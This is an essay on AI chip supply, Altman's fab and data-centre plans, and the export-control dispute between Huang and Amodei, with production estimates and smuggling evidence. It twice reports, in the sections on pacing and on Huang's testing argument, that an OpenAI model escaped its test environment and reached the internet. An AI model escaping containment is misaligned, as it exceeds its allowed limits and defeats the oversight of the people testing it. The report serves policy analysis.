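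Supply has grown fast anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chip designs, so it doesn't show how quickly fabs have expanded. The slowdown is consistent with fabs, memory and packaging having become the limit, but it may just be harder to sustain such rapid growth from a much larger base.

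### From fabs to data centres

By September 2024 Altman had scaled his plans down to hundreds of billions of dollars and turned to American data centres. He took the White House a study called *Infrastructure Is Destiny*, which proposed data centres costing $100 billion each, or about $50,000 per chip in total. Each would hold two million AI chips and draw five gigawatts of power.

In January 2025 he joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. Its backers included SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX, which had both discussed the earlier plan. By August Altman was openly predicting that OpenAI would spend trillions on data centres (Roytburg, 2025), which was not far from the sum he had denied.

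OpenAI kept part of the 2024 scheme. It still promises to buy, and suppliers use that promise to justify expanding, but they pay for their own fabs. Besides its agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, OpenAI signed letters of intent for memory with Samsung and SK hynix in October 2025, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month, or around 40% of world output by press estimates. Altman later recalled that when OpenAI first approached cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers, nearly all said it was crazy, until Microsoft and then Oracle agreed (龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview).

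In October 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House to widen a 35% tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres, servers and more of the chip supply chain. The next month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she wanted the government to "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, meaning that taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI could not. She soon retracted this, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. He said, however, that it had discussed federal loan guarantees for American chip factories, though it had not formally applied for any. He reasoned that a domestic chip supply benefits the whole country, while a data centre mostly benefits its owner.

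OpenAI still has no fab. In June 2026 it presented its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom and TSMC makes. Jalapeño runs finished models for users but doesn't train new ones, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI об’єдналася із Samsung для створення нового покоління чипів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. In September the head of OpenAI's Korean business said the company was working with Samsung to research and produce its next chips. A second foundry would reduce OpenAI's dependence on TSMC, but Hsiao (2026) points out in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* that Samsung's is running out of capacity. OpenAI is in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre owned by a SoftBank-backed company, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. That is about 6% of the capacity of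 one of the five-gigawatt sites in the 2024 study.

In 2024 Altman was looking for investors to pay for TSMC's fabs. TSMC has not come round to his plan, but on 10 November 2026 it approved investing up to $500 million each in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026).

Altman is still interested in fabs. In a July 2026 interview, he named transistors, meaning chipmaking capacity, as OpenAI's first physical bottleneck and power as its second. He also admitted that he had badly underestimated how much compute AI would need (summarized in Chinese in 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, 2026). A month later, he listed fabs, OpenAI's own chips, electricity and finance as parts of what was becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026).

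### Altman's record on export controls

Altman has supported restrictions on China, but with less conviction than Amodei. In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, he argued that a US-led coalition had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. He asked the US government to clarify how it would apply export controls as countries built data centres, and to set rules for which chips they could hold. He took the controls for granted and didn't ask for stricter ones.

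In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, with China in the lowest and given no access. But it wanted to let more countries into the top tier if they committed to democratic principles for AI, so that American companies could sell to them. This suited OpenAI's business, which two months later included a Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates that needed American permission to import its chips.

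By August 2025, Altman doubted that export controls would work. When reporters, including CNBC's, asked whether limits on chip exports reassured him about China, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work." He explained that the government might restrict the wrong thing, or that people might build fabs or find other workarounds. He didn't estimate how much the controls had slowed China down or call for their repeal.

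Altman's reported remarks in 2026 relate to the question only indirectly. In July he said that distillation, which Anthropic blames for much of China's progress, was not among his ten biggest worries, because he expected OpenAI to earn enough from serving customers to pay for training. In September he wrote that no single country or lab should accumulate outsized power. That seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that democracies should hold a commanding lead, at least for a time.

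### Would more fabs make AI more dangerous?

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power large enough that a new method could make AI much more capable all at once. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman used the idea to argue for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people, sooner rather than later. He argued that if AGI came early, there would be fewer chips to run and improve it on, so progress beyond it would be slower and researchers would have more time to solve safety problems as they appeared.

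A year later, Altman was reportedly trying to get far more chips made. Critics saw a contradiction, because if a shortage of compute made early development safer, new fabs would remove that protection. In March 2024, Altman told Fridman that he still thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination.

The timing makes the objection stronger. Altman wanted the extra supply near the end of the decade, and in the same interview he expected "quite capable systems" by then or somewhat sooner. The new fabs would have come too late to help build the first such systems, but they would have sped up the development of later ones.

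The best reply is that an overhang requires underused compute. If demand is as elastic as Altman says, labs will use new chips as they arrive, each generation of models will be a little better than the last, and no spare compute will be left for a sudden jump. Fabs also take years to build, so governments and researchers would see the growth coming. And if chips stayed scarce, a few rich companies would control most of them, which Altman also considers a danger.

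This is a good answer to the worry about idle chips, but chips already in use can be switched to other work. A data centre that serves customers today could run thousands of copies of a new system tomorrow, or help to train its successor. The total stock of chips is therefore what matters, and it is growing quickly. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, if a breakthrough came three years later, the chips sold each quarter would have about 16 times as much computing power. The reply therefore works if progress comes in many small steps but fails if one method suddenly makes all existing hardware far more valuable, and nobody knows which to expect.

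### Altman's answer to the call to slow down

When Amodei called on AI companies to pace frontier AI development in September 2026, Altman agreed within a day. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. In a longer statement that followed, he said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, though not stopping, and that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) adds that Altman would welcome federal rules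 but saw no need to wait for them or for an exemption from antitrust law.

The reported commitments cover how OpenAI trains and checks its models, and would not reduce the number of chips it buys or the number made worldwide. OpenAI announced its work with Samsung three days before Amodei's essay came out, and the talks about Jalapeño came afterwards.

Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI paused training that September after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet. On 30 November, Altman went further and called for limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

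Slowing training while chip supply keeps growing brings back the problem Altman described in 2023. If labs hold back their models for a year, they will resume with far more compute than before, and progress could then be faster than if they had never paused. Amodei's plan also leaves chip supply alone, so it has the same problem. A pause could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make the next models safer. But the companies would then need some limit on how quickly they used the accumulated compute, such as the speed limits on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November.

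## Huang's case for selling to China, and the evidence on export controls

Huang accepts some export controls. Before meeting Republican senators in December 2025, he said he supported export controls but argued that offering Chinese customers only weakened chips would drive them away without slowing Beijing (The Business Standard, *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*). A year later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. So he and Amodei both want America to have more compute than China, but Huang thinks Nvidia can sell to Chinese customers without endangering that lead.

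### Why Huang wants to sell to China

Huang's main worry is Huawei. In remarks prepared for a closed House interview on 1 December 2026, he argued that shutting out American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and set its own technical standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the largest supplier and no American company sells a full competing system. He said the US must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

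Software is a large part of Huang's case. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving their work to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and effort. Huang often says that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they switch to CANN, the models they give away may run best on Huawei's chips, which would give customers in other countries a reason to buy them.

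He also argues that sales in China would pay for American research and jobs. On an earnings call in May 2025, he put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes. Nvidia had just taken a $4.5 billion charge on H20s it could no longer sell there. This argument has weakened as Nvidia has grown. At its latest quarterly rate, the company takes in about $463 billion a year, so $50 billion would add only 11%, although the Chinese market has probably grown too.

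Finally, Huang expects China to build advanced AI with or without Nvidia. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. But a rule against selling Nvidia's chips would be expected to reduce its share, and the controls have failed only if China can replace the chips it can no longer buy.

### The quarrel with Amodei

In April 2025 Anthropic published a post that asked for tighter export controls and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The next month Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons.

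In June, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He also said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and called the claim an outrageous lie.

Huang and Amodei clashed again over Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. Two days after it appeared, Huang told the All-In Summit that its parts about safety deserved attention but that its forecasts were made up and irresponsible, according to a Chinese account of the event (龙, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*). He described recursive self-improvement as a set of sensible engineering methods that a company can use internally as long as it tests the product before release.

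The following day both men spoke at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. Huang said that safety was an engineering problem, that companies did not have to choose between safety and speed, and that no new laws were needed (정, *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, 2026, in Korean). Later that week he called for developing AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026) and put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

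Testing before release is good advice for a faulty product, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about what AI systems do inside a lab. An OpenAI model, for example, escaped its test environment before any customer could use it.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huawei's output has grown fast under the controls. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports only a correlation between the controls and faster Chinese production. China's chip programmes are older than the controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Still, Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to buy someone else's, which has very likely helped Huawei at least a little.

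Nvidia has grown much faster. In its estimates, Epoch AI compares the two companies by converting their chips into equivalent numbers of H100s, the Nvidia model that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed of a leading 2026 chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |

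Huawei's compute therefore comes to just under 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic cites the same 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. Those figures match the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which deliberately assumed very high Huawei output. It assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, for example, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, so the assumption was less generous than it looked, but the paper's conclusion still held because Nvidia's output rose so much. In June 2026 testimony, Feith cited a lower estimate, 1% to 2% of all American production, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

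Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch's newer analysis puts the gap at almost sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, though the two analyses measure speed differently, which may explain part of the increase. Huawei compares better on price, and its newest Ascend may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for running models. Huawei also compensates for its weaker chips by linking far more of them into one system.

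Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 restrictions or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its compute could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC has been adding capacity to make processors, but these are little use for training without fast memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that this capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

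This is a serious problem for Huang's argument. A protected market gives Huawei customers, but Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make, whether or not Nvidia is allowed to compete. Huang could still be right in the longer term, because guaranteed sales give Huawei and its suppliers the money and confidence to build more factories. But even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

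Huang's point about software has better support. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with demanding AI labs that found faults in it. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei's software, because the controls push more of their work onto Ascend chips. Progress has been limited so far. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

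### What China bought when Washington allowed sales

Huang's case depends on Chinese companies buying American chips if Washington lets them. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped the trade. But after the US relented that summer, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, or a few thousand chips, in the quarter to October 2025.

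The H200 did a little better, though none had shipped by late February 2026. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reported at the time that Beijing had approved some imports, with limits meant to protect its drive for self-reliance. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling some of the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge. It has since stopped these sales.

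Nvidia didn't say how many chips it sold. If its data-centre revenue that quarter was no higher than in the next one, 1% of it would be at most about $1.1 billion, or 36,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. An H200 counts as one H100 on Epoch AI's scale, since the two calculate at the same speed and differ mainly in memory. So the permitted sales gave China at most about a sixth of the compute that Huawei produces in an average quarter.

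Beijing itself is thus protecting Huawei's home market, and Washington can't end that protection by granting licences. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be partly true, but it doesn't help his case much now, because Beijing can let in Nvidia's chips where Huawei has nothing comparable and keep them out elsewhere. Huawei plans no chip stronger than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027, according to TrendForce. Sales on those terms would add to China's compute without taking many customers from Huawei. A million H200s would provide more compute than all the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026.

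Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. Anthropic uses the quotation to show that the controls hurt, but it is also evidence against Huang's hope that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

### Do chips hold Chinese labs back?

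China's AI models are not far behind, which suggests that the country has more compute than 4% of Nvidia's output. Moonshot, a lab in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The next month, the research firm Rhodium Group rated China and the rich democracies at parity in AI models but called the democracies dominant in chips, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Brookings reports that Zhipu's GLM-5 relies entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have used 50,000 domestic chips to train a model with a trillion parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

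These examples support Huang's view that China will build AI anyway. But many Chinese labs also use foreign chips. Anthropic cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres. These labs' models therefore can't show how well China would do without Nvidia.

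Moonshot's own expectations are more useful. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas compute. According to Anthropic, executives at other Chinese labs also say a shortage of compute is a main limit on their progress and blame export controls for it. Both sources have an interest in this claim, since the executives want more chips and Anthropic supports export controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider evidence against its position. But DeepSeek lost time when it returned to Nvidia after the failed training run, which fits what the executives say.

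The evidence suggests that a shortage of chips slows Chinese labs but doesn't stop them from building strong models. Distillation and better engineering partly make up for the shortage. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will be a better test than anything so far, because it targets compute that the labs already use. If Moonshot and its competitors keep releasing models at the same pace through 2027, Amodei's case for export controls will look much weaker.

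### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. If the servers were worth $50,000 per chip, which is only a guess, they would have held about 50,000 chips. The $2.5 billion is a quarter of the $10 billion of trade that Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

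Rented chips are harder to count, because a data centre can change its customers without moving any hardware. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, Chairman Tim Scott referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces his statement.

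Huang, the witness, gave up a position he had defended for years. He had once said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). But he told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened further along the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

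Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want some of the chips inspected, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

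When Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he already knew that the government was looking into one of his large customers. This matters for his quarrel with Anthropic because the investigation, though not proof of diversion, was a reason to be less certain.

Huang said in his written statement that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and uses software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect missing chips. EconoTimes reports that the expanded programme will cover more than 100,000 chips at cloud companies outside the United States, about 2% of Nvidia's annual production.

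Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but also that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to break the law and pay middlemen for them. They would have little reason to do so if Huawei could already supply what they need.

### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

In December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why Nvidia wanted to favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that need its chips (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*). Nvidia had said that September that its H20 sales did not affect its ability to supply other customers. This was surely right for H20s already in a warehouse. It is less obviously right for new H200s, which need high-bandwidth memory. That memory is so scarce that Nvidia plans to put less of it in a future flagship chip, according to Epoch AI.

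An H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory and a B300 has 288, so the memory in a million H200s would be enough for about 490,000 B300s, or 8% of the chips Nvidia is making in 2026. American buyers would notice that loss. But actual sales were perhaps 36,000 H200s in a quarter, which used far too little memory to matter. Brookings notes that Washington also capped H200 exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers, so sales would have been limited even if Beijing had wanted more.

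### If superintelligence is not near

Brookings offers a different reason to loosen the controls. It starts from a question that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman raised in Foreign Affairs, which is whether AI progress will speed up towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give America a permanent advantage, and strict controls are justified. If progress levels off, models become ordinary products that compete on price, and the US would be giving up the world's largest chip market for a small and temporary lead.

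The reasoning is sound, but Brookings was wrong to think in February 2026 that progress had levelled off. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By September, Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace. By Brookings' test, this progress is a reason to keep the controls strict.

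The benefits Huang describes, such as Chinese developers staying with CUDA and Huawei having less revenue to invest, would build up over many years, but more Nvidia chips would help Chinese labs within months.
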